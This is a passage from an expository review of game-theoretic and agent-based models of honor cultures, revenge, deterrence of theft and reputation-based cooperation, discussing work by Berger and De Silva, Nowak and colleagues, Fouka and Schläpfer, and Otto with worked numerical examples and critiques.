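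In the simpler version of the model, an owner's reputation depends on how he last reacted to a theft. He is seen as tough if he fought and weak if he yielded. If people leave his property alone, his reputation doesn't change.

Let x be the share of owners who always fight, while the rest always yield. A passerby who always takes earns (1 − x)v − xc on average, one who always respects earns 0, and one who checks earns (1 − x)v − a. Checking is better than always taking if x is above a/c, and better than always respecting if x is below 1 − a/v. With v = c = 1 and a = 0.2, checking is the best of the three when between 20 and 80 percent of owners fight. At 50 percent, a checker averages 0.3 and the other two average 0.

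Whether an owner does better by fighting depends on whom he meets. An owner known to fight keeps v when he meets a checker but loses c when he meets someone who always takes. An owner known to yield loses his property to both. Fighting is therefore the better strategy if the share of checkers times v is larger than the share of takers times c. If v and c are equal, fighting is better whenever checkers outnumber takers.

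If the population starts out mixed, owners differ in whether they will fight, so passersby begin to check, and this checking makes fighting the better choice for owners. Once more than 80 percent of owners fight, checkers can no longer take enough from the remaining yielders to make checking worthwhile, and people begin to respect everyone's property without checking. In the end nobody checks or takes, and most owners are prepared to fight but never have to. Berger and De Silva call the checkers a catalyst because deterrence could not have arisen without them, although they disappear.

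Deterrence can continue after checkers disappear, but only because they can return. Where nobody steals, yielders may become more common by chance, as doves can among retaliators. If yielders exceed 20 percent, checking becomes worthwhile again, checkers take from the yielders, and fighting regains its advantage. The only state that passes a strict test of stability is the one in which everyone takes and everyone yields, where a lone fighter gets into one harmful fight after another. But only a small range of starting points leads to that state when the burden of getting information is small compared with the harm of fighting, and Berger and De Silva point out that people can often learn a reputation just by taking part in gossip.

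They also ran an agent-based model with 10,000 individuals who made occasional mistakes and copied whichever strategy had made their friends richest. In a run with v = 1, c = 1.5 and a = 0.1, about 70 percent came to respect property unconditionally and about 20 percent went on checking. Mistakes and experiments kept enough yielders in the population to make checking worthwhile, and a little theft and fighting continued.

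In a second version of the model, better information destroys deterrence. Passersby see enough of an owner's past reactions to know how often he fights. Taking from someone who fights with probability v/(v + c) gains a passerby nothing on average, so those who check come to use that probability as their threshold and take only from owners who fight less often. With v = 1 and c = 1.5, the threshold is 40 percent. Owners have no reason to fight more often than the threshold requires, so they gather around it and become so alike that checking is no longer worthwhile. Passersby stop checking, owners who yield return because nobody can tell them apart, and finally passersby who take without checking arrive and rob everyone. This happened in a simulated run where passersby saw the last 35 reactions.

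The collapse requires owners who can precisely control how often they fight, and passersby who see enough incidents to estimate that rate. A herder who suffers three thefts in his life can't show anyone a fighting rate of 40 percent. The version of the model in which people remember what he did last time is more realistic for him, and there fighting only some of the time never benefits him. Berger and De Silva see everyday respect for other people's belongings as a real case of successful deterrence, but this is weaker support because most places where it can be observed also have police.

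### Punishing people who refuse to help

A man can also suffer because someone withholds help he needs. Dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind asked in *The evolution of punishment through reputation* (2011) whether punishing people who withhold help could evolve. Earlier models had suggested that it could not, because a punisher, like a retaliator among doves, lowers his own payoff to produce a benefit that others share.

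They showed mathematically that if people hear about a punishment and become more likely to help the punisher later, that help can make up for what he lost by punishing, as prevented thefts did for the cattle owner. Punishment could still evolve in simulations with up to 40 more complicated strategies, including some that judged people by their generosity and others that punished those who had cooperated. In *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation* (2013), the same three researchers tested the idea on people playing a helping game with observers, controlling for other kinds of reputation. Punishers recovered their losses through the help they later received.

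Berger and De Silva treat refusing help as a form of taking, because the refuser keeps something at the other's expense and the other can give up some payoff to strike back. They object that in earlier models of this kind, people learned reputations without giving up any payoff, and each individual either always punished or never did. An informed person could therefore predict exactly how someone would respond from a single observation. Before the evolution starts, these two assumptions have already removed much of the difficulty of making a threat believable.

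Someone who refuses to help a cheat may look like a cheat himself. In *Coevolution of Third-Party Punishment and Punishment Reputation Dependency*, Ozaki and Ihara deal with this by having punishers act only if the person refused help was in good standing. That rule requires everyone to track two people's reputations. Bystanders don't need it when an owner fights a thief, because they judge the owner only by how he responded to being robbed.

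### False reputations and conflicting results

Bystanders make everyone fight more in Johnstone's model but can almost end fighting in Berger and De Silva's. Much of the difference comes from what they record. Johnstone's bystanders record who won, so a man who fought hard and lost is treated like one who ran away, and the next eavesdropper attacks him. A man can also improve his record by attacking somebody weak. In Berger and De Silva's model, bystanders record only how a man responds to a theft, whatever the outcome, and stealing adds nothing to his reputation.

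Honor codes that require a man to counterattack, win or lose, resemble the second system. The first is closer to settings such as those governed by the "codes of the street." Windzio and Baier cite the sociologist Elijah Anderson, who found that young people living by these codes gained status by looking for victims to demonstrate their boldness on. Violence should be more common where people admire the winner than where they admire the man who stood up for himself.

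Baker and colleagues also let eavesdroppers misjudge who won. In the version where each genotype produces a mixture of the three types, fighting falls back to its level without eavesdroppers as these judgments approach random guessing. When injuries do little harm, some error can even help the eavesdropper himself, because two eavesdroppers who have both just lost would otherwise fight each other, and a mistake by one of them prevents this. With moderate relatedness, injuries that do little harm and very unreliable information, there can be slightly less fighting than if nobody eavesdropped.

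In McElreath's model, a little error also favors people who act on reputations. The checkers in Berger and De Silva's model suggest a possible reason, which is that reputations are worth knowing only while people differ, and mistakes keep them different. But only one report in a thousand is false in their published runs, so the results tell us little about a village where rumor is often wrong. In their model, a false reputation for toughness can also last longer than one for weakness. A man who seldom fights but fought last time can be left alone for years, provided that everyone he meets checks his reputation first. A man wrongly thought weak soon attracts another thief and can correct his reputation by fighting back. As in the cattle model, nobody takes revenge on the wrong man.

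The models also differ on the effect of stakes. According to McElreath, acting on reputations does well when the prize is large relative to the harm from losing a fight. In Berger and De Silva's simulations, deterrence fails when the harm from fighting is small relative to the prize, and takers and yielders prevail. The first result concerns the success of a strategy and the second the safety of property, but their implications conflict. If cattle in a district suddenly doubled in value, McElreath's model implies that a man there would have more reason to care who is known to fight, while Berger and De Silva's simulations suggest that thieves may stop caring about such reputations.

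## A simulation of honor, aggression and police

In the models with bystanders, the victim of an attack can fight or yield but has no police to call. *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* (Nowak, Gelfand and colleagues, *Psychological Science*, 2016) simulates a population with police. The population includes people who attack, people who always fight back and people who rely on the law, and the simulation varies how often the police come when called. Dov Cohen, one of the paper's five authors, had set out the herding hypothesis with Nisbett twenty years earlier.

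### How the simulation works

This is an agent-based model in which each agent is a simulated person. The agents live on a 100-by-100 grid. Each is linked to the 48 agents within three rows and columns of it, and random links across the grid add about one more contact per agent. The links imitate the way people know most of their neighbors and a few people elsewhere. Agents meet only their contacts.

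At the start, a quarter of the population follows each of four strategies.

| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Aggressive | Attack contacts who seem weaker |
| Honor | When challenged, always fight back, even against someone stronger |
| Interest | When challenged, call the police |
| Rational | When challenged, fight someone weaker and surrender to someone stronger |

Interest agents represent people in a dignity culture, who leave punishment to the state. Aggressive agents start most challenges, though honor agents occasionally start one. "Rational" agents choose each response according to who is stronger, and the label does not mean that their strategy does best.

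Every agent has a strength between 0 and 1. Strength influences who wins a fight, and an agent whose strength falls too low dies. Other agents cannot see an agent's strength, only its reputation, which starts out equal to its strength and then changes with its behavior. Agents use reputation to decide whom to attack and when to surrender. Reputation is therefore a single number that covers both whether an agent will fight and whether it would win.

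Agents also die at random, which represents aging. A new agent replaces each one that dies and usually copies the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts. Very occasionally it draws one of the original four strategies at random instead, so no strategy can disappear for good. Survivors regain 0.5 percent of strength in every step.

Nowak and colleagues varied the effectiveness of authorities and the toughness of the environment. Effectiveness is the probability that the police act when an agent calls them, and it ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Toughness is the strength an agent needs to stay alive, and it ranged from 5 to 60 percent of the maximum. The researchers consider 90 percent a realistic upper limit for effectiveness and a toughness of 40 percent about as harsh as any modern society. At that toughness, roughly half of the agents die in the first step, which the researchers compare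 to dying before adulthood.

They tried 5,500 combinations of the two and ran each one ten times. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and agents had an average of one chance to interact per step. The published results are averages over the last 30,000 steps, because by then the starting shares no longer affected the outcome.

### One challenge in numbers

The article ranks the gains and losses from a challenge, but the simulation draws the losses of strength at random. The numbers below are fixed so that they are easier to follow. Most come from Zia's *ABM of Honor Culture*, a public computer program with the same four types of agent. The others are illustrative values that fit the article's ranking.

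Suppose an aggressive agent with strength and reputation both at 0.60 challenges an agent with both at 0.40. The table shows the outcome for each agent.

| What happens | Target's strength | Target's reputation | Attacker's strength | Attacker's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fights and wins | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Target fights and loses | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.605 |
| Target gives up | 0.395 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
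| Target calls, police come | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Target calls, police do not come | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.615 |

If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, the target wins four fights in ten. It loses an average of 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.026 in strength by fighting, about five times as much as by giving up. If it calls the police and they don't come, it loses 0.03. When they come 5 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.0285, so calling is worse than fighting, and it also damages the caller's reputation. With these numbers, giving up preserves the most strength unless the police come at least five times in six.

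An honor agent therefore loses by fighting at first and can gain only later, as the cattle owner did. Each fight raises its reputation by 0.024 on average. Even a defeat adds 0.02, because the model treats standing up to a stronger attacker as a sign of courage. If its chance of winning stayed the same, nine fights would raise its reputation from 0.40 to about 0.62, and attackers with a reputation of 0.60 would then leave it alone. But those fights would also reduce its strength by 0.23. At a toughness of 25 percent, the agent would die before finishing them unless it had time to recover between them.

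An honor agent that survives this period looks stronger than it is, so aggressors avoid it. Its strength then recovers and may eventually come close to its apparent strength.

### Weak and strong authorities

Honor agents survived wherever the police were weak, even in very tough environments. They became rare once police effectiveness exceeded 50 percent, even in mild environments. Aggressive agents survived and disappeared under the same conditions as honor agents. Where the police were reliable, interest agents and rational agents made up nearly the whole population.

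The abstract calls both the reliability of institutions and the toughness of the environment crucial. As the article describes the results, however, police effectiveness matters more, since honor agents survive in tough places with bad police and die out in mild places with good police. Toughness, which determines how much harm kills an agent, is also a poor stand-in for the scarcity that many explanations of honor cultures emphasize. Scarcity gives people more reason to steal, but a tougher environment gives no agent in the simulation an extra reason to attack.

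Nowak and colleagues also compared nations, using the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. People had less confidence in their police and courts in nations whose constitutions contained more language about honor. This agrees with the simulation but supports it only weakly, because the surveys measured confidence in the police rather than their effectiveness. People who think a man should settle his own quarrels may distrust even competent police.

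### Why no strategy stays on top

At a toughness of 25 percent and an effectiveness of 5 percent, the population never stabilized. In the run that the article describes in detail, aggressive agents formed a cluster in the upper left of the grid. It grew, two more clusters appeared, and aggressors came to dominate the grid. Small groups of honor agents then formed on the borders of the aggressors' territory and pushed into it. When the honor agents had almost eliminated the aggressors, pockets of rational agents expanded and replaced most of the honor agents. With few honor agents left, a new cluster of aggressors appeared in the lower left, and the sequence began again.

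The rules suggest why rational agents displace honor agents. A reputation for fighting back is useful only against aggressors, so it loses most of its value when aggressors become rare. An honor agent still has to fight whoever challenges it, and it sometimes picks a fight itself. A rational agent surrenders when it seems weaker, and it loses little by doing so. Doves could spread among retaliators in the hawk-dove game for a similar reason.

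Nowak and colleagues compare this pattern to the predator-prey cycles that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra modeled mathematically in the 1920s. Foxes multiply when rabbits are plentiful, eat too many of them and then starve, after which the rabbits recover. In the simulation, the aggressors correspond to the rabbits because the number of honor agents follows the number of aggressors.

With A for the number of aggressors and H for the number of honor agents, the classic equations would be

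dA/dt = rA − aAH

dH/dt = bAH − mH.

The number of aggressors, A, grows at rate r when nobody opposes them and falls by aAH through encounters with honor agents, whose number is H. The number of honor agents rises by bAH through the same encounters and otherwise declines at rate m. Over a full cycle, there are on average m/b aggressors and r/a honor agents.

In these equations, jailing everyone caught fighting would increase the average number of aggressors. If the police remove both types at the same additional rate e, the average number of aggressors rises to (m + e)/b, and the average number of honor agents falls to (r − e)/a. Volterra worked out this result for fishing. In the cattle model, a state that punished revenge but did little about theft had a similar effect.

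The article does not test this and bases the comparison on the shape of the curves. The equations may also not fit, because they describe two populations, while the cycle in the simulation includes a third, the rational agents. Foxes decline because they run out of food, whereas honor agents decline because a strategy with smaller losses replaces them, and aggressors then replace that one. This is closer to rock, paper, scissors, in which each move beats one of the others and loses to the third.

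Because of these cycles, the published share of honor agents under weak authorities is an average that the population may seldom resemble. The last 30,000 steps usually contained at least seven cycles, so one cycle took no more than about 4,300 steps. Observers who visited such a society at different times could find an honor culture, widespread banditry or relative peace, with no change in policing.

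### Removing honor agents and freezing their reputations

Nowak and colleagues ran the simulation without honor agents to find out what those agents contribute. Only aggressive agents survived when the authorities were weak, but they died out when the authorities were more effective, leaving interest agents and rational agents.

So honor agents were not needed where the police were effective. Without effective police, rational agents survived because neighboring honor agents fought the aggressors, and the rational agents then displaced those neighbors. Nowak and colleagues conclude from the number of aggressive agents that honor cultures can restrain aggression that would otherwise be uncontrolled. The article does not report whether fewer agents fought or died violently when honor agents were present. As in the models with bystanders, having fewer willing fighters does not necessarily mean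 having fewer fights.

In another test, honor agents kept the reputations they were born with, whatever they did. They almost disappeared where the authorities were weak, and aggressors took over. Honor agents in this version still fought every attacker and lost strength each time, but fighting didn't change their reputations, so it didn't deter future attackers.

The result supports the idea that honor agents depend on their reputations to survive. But the test removes all gains in reputation at once, whether for winning, losing bravely or starting a fight, so it does not show which of these gains honor agents need. If the agents judged one another only by who had won, as Johnstone's eavesdroppers did, a weak honor agent would gain nothing from most of its fights, and honor might survive only among strong agents.

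### What the rules build in

A simulation can only show what follows from its rules, and several of these rules favor one strategy over another before the simulation starts.

#### The shame of calling the police

An agent that calls the police loses more reputation than one that surrenders, even if the police come and punish the attacker. The stated reason is that people take a call to the authorities as a sign that the caller will never fight. This is realistic for an honor culture. *Book Review*, an online essay on Tamler Sommers's *Why Honor Matters*, says that members of such cultures widely regard appealing to a third party as shameful, and cites the American saying "snitches get stitches".

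However, the simulation applies the same penalty in every population, even where almost everyone calls the police. In a dignity culture, a man who reports an assault does not usually lose his neighbors' respect. Because the penalty is fixed, the simulation cannot explain how the shame arises or why it fades.

The penalty also makes one of the main results more convincing than the other. Interest agents prosper under effective police even though every call makes them look weaker, so they would probably prosper without the penalty too. Their failure under weak police is less informative, because each call marks them as an easy target and they also suffer harm when no police come. If calling the police damaged their reputation no more than surrendering does, they might survive with somewhat less effective police.

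#### Attacks without loot

Aggressive agents in the simulation take nothing from their victims. If the target gives up, the attacker gains reputation and keeps its strength. If the target fights, both lose strength. Aggression in the model is therefore more like killing a neighbor's cattle than stealing them.

Aggressors can still spread, because a good reputation protects them from one another, and when their attacks kill neighbors, copies of the survivors replace the dead. But thieves steal to get something, and the simulation leaves out this motive. If each surrender also transferred some strength to the attacker, rational agents would make aggressors stronger by giving up. The police would then have to offset this gain before doing the aggressor any net harm, so aggression would probably survive at higher levels of police effectiveness.

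The simulation can support the claim that weak authorities favor honor, but it cannot test the herding hypothesis that herders need honor more than farmers do. It contains neither herds nor fields, and nothing in it depends on how portable a victim's property is.

#### Strategies for life

Each agent keeps its strategy until it dies, so honor agents fight even when fighting is foolish. This makes their threat believable, but the model doesn't explain why a person would carry it out. Berger and De Silva raised the same objection to earlier models of punishment.

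Aggressors cannot learn from the police either. They attack agents with low reputations, and every call lowers an interest agent's reputation, so interest agents remain attractive targets even where the police nearly always come. In the numerical example, a successful call reduces the attacker's strength by 0.04. When the police are 60 percent effective, an aggressor therefore loses as much strength on average by attacking a caller as by attacking an honor agent of the same strength, but aggressors avoid only agents with high reputations. The police in this simulation deter nobody. They end aggression by weakening aggressors until they die, whereas a real thief who keeps getting arrested might stop stealing or move elsewhere.

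Real victims are also more flexible than simulated ones. The FulBe herders whom Moritz studied chose between fighting, fleeing and going to the police depending on who the thief was. No type in the simulation both fights and calls the police, so it leaves out people who call the police first and retaliate only if nobody comes.

#### Reputations that everyone knows

Every agent automatically knows the true reputation of any agent it meets. This is equivalent to setting the share of informed thieves in the cattle model to 1, the value most favorable to retaliation. Honor agents would presumably do worse among strangers or where rumors were often false.

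The agents in Nowak and colleagues' simulation also never move. Honor agents began spreading from small clusters on the edge of the aggressors' territory, and frequent moves might break up such clusters. *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (2016) describes a grid model of ethnocentrism, the tendency to favor one's own group, in which individuals could switch places with a randomly chosen other. The groups formed dense clusters when few individuals switched.

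#### What the robustness checks cover

The authors report that their results hold when they change parameter values, the level of aggression, the speed of recovery and the network of contacts, and when they remove reputation. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern depends on one particular parameter value or network.

Most of the choices discussed here are rules, which may stay the same when the model's numbers change. The article does not mention a version in which attackers take something, agents change their strategy, or calling the police brings no shame. Running such versions would show whether the 50 percent limit and the cycles are general or depend on these particular rules.

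### Replications and later models

No other team appears to have reproduced the simulation. CoMSES, a network that catalogues such models, found no public code for Nowak and colleagues' version, so anyone checking it has to rebuild it from the published description.

Zia's program has the same four types but is not a replication. No results are reported for it, and its rules differ in several ways. The stronger side wins every fight, and an agent whose call goes unanswered loses no strength. Most importantly, aggressors choose their targets at random from everyone within reach, regardless of reputation. A reputation for fighting back therefore deters no attacks, though it can still lead a rational agent to surrender. If honor agents did well in this program, it would have to be for a different reason than the one in the article.

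The same five authors and a sixth published a related model in *The Importance of Being Unearnest* (Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, 2022). It replaces the street confrontation with an exchange in which one agent offers to cooperate and the other can return the favor or keep what the first one invested. Cheating brings a material gain, unlike attacks in the earlier simulation. Victims can punish the cheat, and if the cheat strikes back, the dispute can become a feud. The agents have no police to call, so this model does not retest the effect of authorities.

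In the 2016 simulation, the starting shares of the strategies made no difference in the long run. Hernandez and colleagues cast some doubt on this, because they found founder effects, in which some strategies needed a critical mass at the beginning to become established. The 2016 result may be partly due to the rule that keeps reintroducing every strategy. History might matter more where newcomers with other customs seldom arrive, as it did for the two valleys with the same herds and opposite customs. Hernandez and colleagues also made their code and data public and tested two of their predictions on human participants.

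A model built on different principles also produces cycles. In *Agent-based dynamics of criminal propensity*, Holland, Saynor and colleagues (2026) let each individual's inclination to commit crimes change during life, through dealings with others and through witnessing what happens between third parties. The model can settle at a stable level under certain conditions, but in most simulations it kept oscillating. So letting individuals' inclinations change does not necessarily stop the cycles. However, the mechanism is too different for this result to confirm the particular sequence of aggressors, honor agents and rational agents.

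In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, the economist Max Otto (2026) complains that researchers who simulate evolutionary games often choose strategies without connecting them to any real culture or institution. He lists the 2016 article by Nowak and colleagues among the few partial exceptions, because it examines how a society's circumstances affect the way its members enforce cooperation. Otto takes cultural beliefs such as honor as given and works out which kinds of enforcement they support, while the 2016 simulation starts from the police and derives the culture. In a real society, culture and policing probably influence each other.

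### Does the policy conclusion follow?

Nowak and colleagues argue that Western foreign policy exports rational, interest-based ways of handling conflict to places where authorities are weak and people have needed honor to survive. They conclude that these strategies will fail unless someone first strengthens the institutions there.

In the simulation, agents using the interest strategy called the police, and they never became powerful when the police were 5 percent effective. This supports the view that teaching people to report crimes to officers who do not come would leave them worse off, and the numerical example shows why.

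The claim about rational strategies is harder to reconcile with the results. At the same 5 percent police effectiveness, rational agents replaced most of the honor agents in every cycle and lost ground only when the aggressors returned. They therefore flourished for part of each cycle without any change in the police. The results support the weaker claim that rational agents failed to last, but this was also true of honor agents.

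The paper's advice also concerns a change that the simulation never makes, since police effectiveness stays the same throughout each run. If the starting shares do not matter in the long run, a permanent rise from 5 to 80 percent should eventually leave few honor agents, but the runs do not show how long this takes or how much violence occurs on the way. The rules suggest that the change would start slowly, because the police act only when called, and few agents call them after a long period of weak authority. Aggressors would at first go on fighting honor agents as before, and interest agents would have to multiply before the improvement had much effect. The real transition might be quicker, because people can change their minds faster than a population can replace its dead, provided that they noticed the improvement and believed it would last.

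A government also could not adopt 50 percent as a target, because the limit depends on how severe each police intervention is. With the numbers used above, when an interest agent is attacked, the attacker loses 0.04p on average, where p is the effectiveness of the authorities, and the victim loses 0.03(1 − p). The attacker loses more than the victim once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percent. If each intervention hurt the attacker twice as much, that figure would drop to about 27 percent. This comparison leaves out reputation and the other types of agent, so it shows the effect of severity but not the exact point at which aggressors die out. Similarly, the court in the cattle model could suffice at 25 percent because its fine was four times what the thief gained.

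The simulation represents police effectiveness as a single number, but in a real district the chance that the police act depends on how far away they are, whether they take bribes, whether witnesses will talk and whether the officer is related to the thief. An honor culture can lower that chance by making witnesses ashamed to testify. A donor who pays for more police stations would change only some of these factors, and could not learn from the simulation which of them matters most. *Practicality of Agent-Based Modeling of Civil Violence* (2015) makes a similar criticism of Joshua Epstein's simulation of riots, in which citizens rebel or stay quiet depending on their grievances and the number of police nearby. Parameters such as hardship and legitimacy stand in for complicated social processes, so the paper treats Epstein's simulation as a description of unrest and not as an explanation.

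## Reputations for punishing and reputations for cooperating

Otto gives examples of the different ways societies keep people honest without a central authority. The moral code of the Pashtun tribes demands violent revenge for dishonesty. Chinese clans historically shut dishonest members out of future dealings, and Quechua farming communities relied on obligations to return favors.

The cattle owner in the earlier model could only yield or retaliate. Refusing to deal with the thief would not have hurt the thief, who wanted only the owner's animals. But people who trade, share work or marry into one another's families need partners, and they can lose them by cheating. Weak courts therefore do not by themselves produce an honor culture, because people can also shun cheats. Shunning depends on reputations for cooperation, meaning what others believe about how likely someone is to deal fairly.

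### One game, two kinds of reputation

In *Culture Clash*, Fouka and Schläpfer (2022) compare both kinds of reputation in one game. Members of a large group meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to contribute to a joint project. Contributing costs a player e and gives each player in the pair b. The cost varies from player to player but is always between b and 2b. The table shows the payoff to the player on the left for b = 3 and e = 4, numbers chosen here for easy arithmetic.

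| | Other contributes | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2 | −1 |
| **Cheats** | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both contribute than if both cheat. A player can also refuse to take part, in which case he loses 1 and the other gets 0. In a second stage, either player can give up k to reduce the other's payoff by h. The same two players rarely meet again, so a player's behavior affects his future only through what the rest of the group hears about it.

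Suppose the group keeps track of who contributes. Members contribute when they meet someone in good standing, refuse to deal with known cheats, and never punish. A player who contributes gives up e − b compared with cheating. In return he stays in good standing, which brings him b from his next partner if that partner is one of the share G who contribute. He should therefore contribute if

e − b ≤ δGb,

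where δ is again the weight he puts on the next period. With δ = 0.9 and G = 0.8, the right side is 2.16, so a man whose contribution costs him 4 is honest. The option of refusing keeps people who shun a cheat from looking like cheats themselves, since a refusal leaves both players' records as they were.

Now suppose the group keeps track only of whether the victims of cheats strike back. Members contribute when they meet a known punisher and cheat everybody else, including honest people who are too mild to retaliate. Contributing to a punisher is worthwhile if e − b ≤ h, because cheating him would bring more harm than profit. Let s be the share of people who contribute when they face a known punisher. A victim should then punish if

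k ≤ δsb/(1 − δs).

This condition is the same as the cattle owner's, except that the partner's contribution b replaces the stolen animals L. If s is 0.8, a victim should be willing to give up as much as 7.7 to punish a partner who withheld a contribution of 3.

Either kind of reputation can thus sustain cooperation. Fouka and Schläpfer contradict themselves about the effect of patience, writing first that punishment does better when δ is low and then that it does better when δ is high. Their formulas determine which claim is correct, and the table applies them to the numbers in their illustration to show how often people contribute.

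| Patience (δ) | Group that shuns cheats | Group that punishes cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 82% | 64% |

Punishment deters impatient people from cheating better than shunning does. Shunning hurts a cheat only later, so the threat works only if he cares about the future, whereas a beating hurts him at once and only the punisher has to think ahead.

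Fouka and Schläpfer suggest that herders rely on punishment because they live far apart and seldom meet. They take rare meetings to mean a high δ, but δ should be lower when meetings are rare, because the next one is further off. With this correction, their model does support their suggestion about herders.

Schläpfer showed in 2018 that the two kinds of reputation can evolve and coexist. In that model, as Fouka and Schläpfer summarize it, cooperation in a population of cheats is likely to begin with the help of reputations for punishing. The conditions above suggest that this is because a beating hurts a cheat even if everyone else cheats too. Shunning hurts him only if there are cooperators whose company he would miss, so it has no force when G is close to zero.

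### When the two kinds of group meet

Suppose members of two groups sometimes meet, but each group knows only its own members' records. If both groups shun cheats, a man who cheats an outsider damages his reputation in his own group, so he has a reason to be honest with outsiders. If both groups rely on punishment, a victim has to retaliate against outsiders as well as insiders, or his own group will think he is weak. Outsiders can foresee this, so they have a reason to cooperate.

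In the model, cooperation fails when a member of a punishing group meets a member of a shunning group. The shunner has no reason to punish cheating, because his own group does not value punishment. The member of the punishing group can therefore cheat and gain 3 instead of 2 without being punished or losing standing in his own group. Every member of the punishing group cheats in these meetings, however little he would lose by contributing.

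Some shunners still contribute, but only because they fear the other man will punish them otherwise. Their own group learns to ignore these contributions, since someone who contributes out of fear may well cheat his neighbors. Contributions are half as common as between two punishing groups. Sharing gossip across the border does not solve the problem, because the punishing group's members learn which shunners are honest but still have no reason to be honest in return. If the shunners can choose whom they meet, they avoid the punishing group altogether.

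Fouka and Schläpfer see this pattern in conflicts between herders and farmers in Africa's Sahel. According to surveys there, conflicts often start when herders damage crops. Farmers tend to respond by putting up fences and denying the herders water, and some have moved away. Fouka and Schläpfer acknowledge that competition for land and water may explain much of this without any difference in reputations.

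The breakdown depends on the assumption that each group can track only one kind of behavior. If a punishing group also despised men who cheat strangers, its members would have a reason to be honest with shunners. Many honor codes require honesty and hospitality, so the model may describe a purer type of honor culture than most real ones.

### Revenge in folklore and conflict between groups

No dataset records which kind of reputation a society relies on, so Fouka and Schläpfer use a catalog of traditional stories from roughly 1,000 societies. For each society, they calculate the share of story motifs that the catalog links to words such as "revenge", "retaliation" and "punishment". They test whether conflict is more common between groups whose shares differ widely.

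Their first test covers about 23,900 children of immigrants in the European Social Survey, who said whether they belonged to a group that faces discrimination in their country. They were more likely to say yes if revenge was much more common in the stories of their parents' country than in those of the country where they lived. A difference in the other direction had no clear effect. The model predicts this pattern if members of shunning groups avoid people from punishing groups. The estimates imply that someone of Egyptian origin is about 4 percentage points more likely to report discrimination in Britain than in Greece, where revenge motifs are nearly as common as in Egypt. Differences in how often stories mention violence or cheating did not predict more reports of discrimination.

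The survey measures whether people feel that others discriminate against their group. It does not show that anyone in these groups had cheated a native, or that natives avoided them for that reason. The test therefore leaves out the main step in the model, in which cheating causes the avoidance.

The second test covers armed conflict in Africa and Asia between the ethnic group that controls a government and groups without power. When the difference in revenge motifs was one standard deviation larger, the likelihood of conflict was 0.25 standard deviations higher. This estimate is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent.

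The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the estimate is unstable. It more than quadruples, to about 1.1, when Fouka and Schläpfer control for other differences between the groups, such as language, religion and terrain. They find this reassuring, but the number of observations also falls from 3,968 to 2,157. In a further check with 550 observations, the estimate reaches 354, which is too large to be meaningful.

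The best evidence for the theory is that the predicted likelihood of conflict was lowest between groups that both tell many stories about revenge. If a taste for revenge simply made people violent, these pairs should fight the most. But civil wars differ greatly from a game between two strangers. The data include only conflicts that killed at least 25 people, and rebels usually fight the government over power as well as over how its supporters treat them.

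### Patience, honor beliefs and close ties

Fouka and Schläpfer take each group's kind of reputation as given, whereas Otto asks which beliefs make people invest in gossip or in revenge. In his model, two people make a deal. For example, a merchant entrusts goods to an agent and offers him a reward r for honesty. An honest agent keeps r, and the merchant gains 1 − r. A dishonest agent keeps 1, and the merchant loses 1. The merchant can then spend k to do the agent harm h, and can warn a share g of the other merchants.

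An agent who is always honest earns r in every period, which is worth r/(1 − δ) in total. One who cheats gets 1 − h now and afterwards can deal only with the share 1 − g who have not heard about it. The smallest reward that keeps him honest is therefore

r = (1 − h)(1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − g)).

Otto treats r as a measure of reciprocity, or how much two partners must do for each other to keep their relationship honest. Without gossip or revenge, r is 1 and the merchant earns nothing from the deal. With δ = 0.9, r falls to 0.18 if half of the other merchants hear about cheating, and to 0.09 if the cheat also suffers harm of 0.5.

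Gossip takes effort, so merchants should spread only as much of it as is worthwhile. Otto's formula for the best amount is

g = 1 − [1 − √(δ(1 − δ)(1 − h))]/δ.

Without revenge, this gives 0.22 for δ = 0.9 and 0.18 for δ = 0.95. Patient agents fear even slight damage to their reputations, so merchants need less gossip to keep them honest. Below δ = 0.8, however, more patience increases the need for gossip. The threat of revenge reduces the need for gossip. Close reciprocal ties increase it, because a merchant who has to give his partners a great deal to keep them honest benefits more if the community helps keep them honest.

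The formulas above assume that people apply the same moral standards to everyone. Where people feel bound to be honest only within their own group, merchants do not trust outsiders, so a cheat who loses his reputation in his own group cannot find trading partners in another. Each warning therefore harms him more, and the best amount of gossip rises from 0.22 to 0.25 with two groups and δ = 0.9.

Patience makes shunning more effective in Fouka and Schläpfer's model but reduces gossip in Otto's. The two results are compatible, because constant talk about cheats may be a sign that the fear of being shunned is weak.

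For revenge, Otto calculates the most that a victim could be willing to spend. It is zero in a dignity culture. In an honor culture where people apply the same standards to everyone, the limit is

k ≤ δ[(1 − r)(1 − h) − r]/[(1 − δ)(1 − h)].

The difference between the cultures comes from what bystanders conclude when a victim does nothing. In an honor culture, they take him for an amoral person who will never retaliate, and agents who deal with him later cheat him, so he spends k to avoid this. In a dignity culture, bystanders learn nothing about a person from inaction, so a victim has no reason to spend anything. Otto shows that each set of beliefs can sustain itself once people hold it.

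A more patient victim has a higher limit because he puts more weight on the future deals he is protecting. With g and h both 0.5, he could spend up to 6.5 if δ is 0.9, but only 2 if δ is 0.8. Reciprocal ties lower the limit. If circumstances outside the model forced merchants to double the reward from 0.09 to 0.18, the limit would fall from 6.5 to about 4, because each future deal would bring in less and so a reputation for revenge would protect less.

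Otto tested these predictions on 128 preindustrial societies, using anthropologists' reports for their enforcement practices and folklore for their beliefs. He also used surveys from present-day regions, covering 272 regions in 46 countries for reputation and 184 regions in 31 countries for revenge. The table shows his estimates with all the main controls, including one for the presence or quality of courts. Each figure is the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a trait, measured in percentage points for the historical societies and in standard deviations (SD) for the regions.

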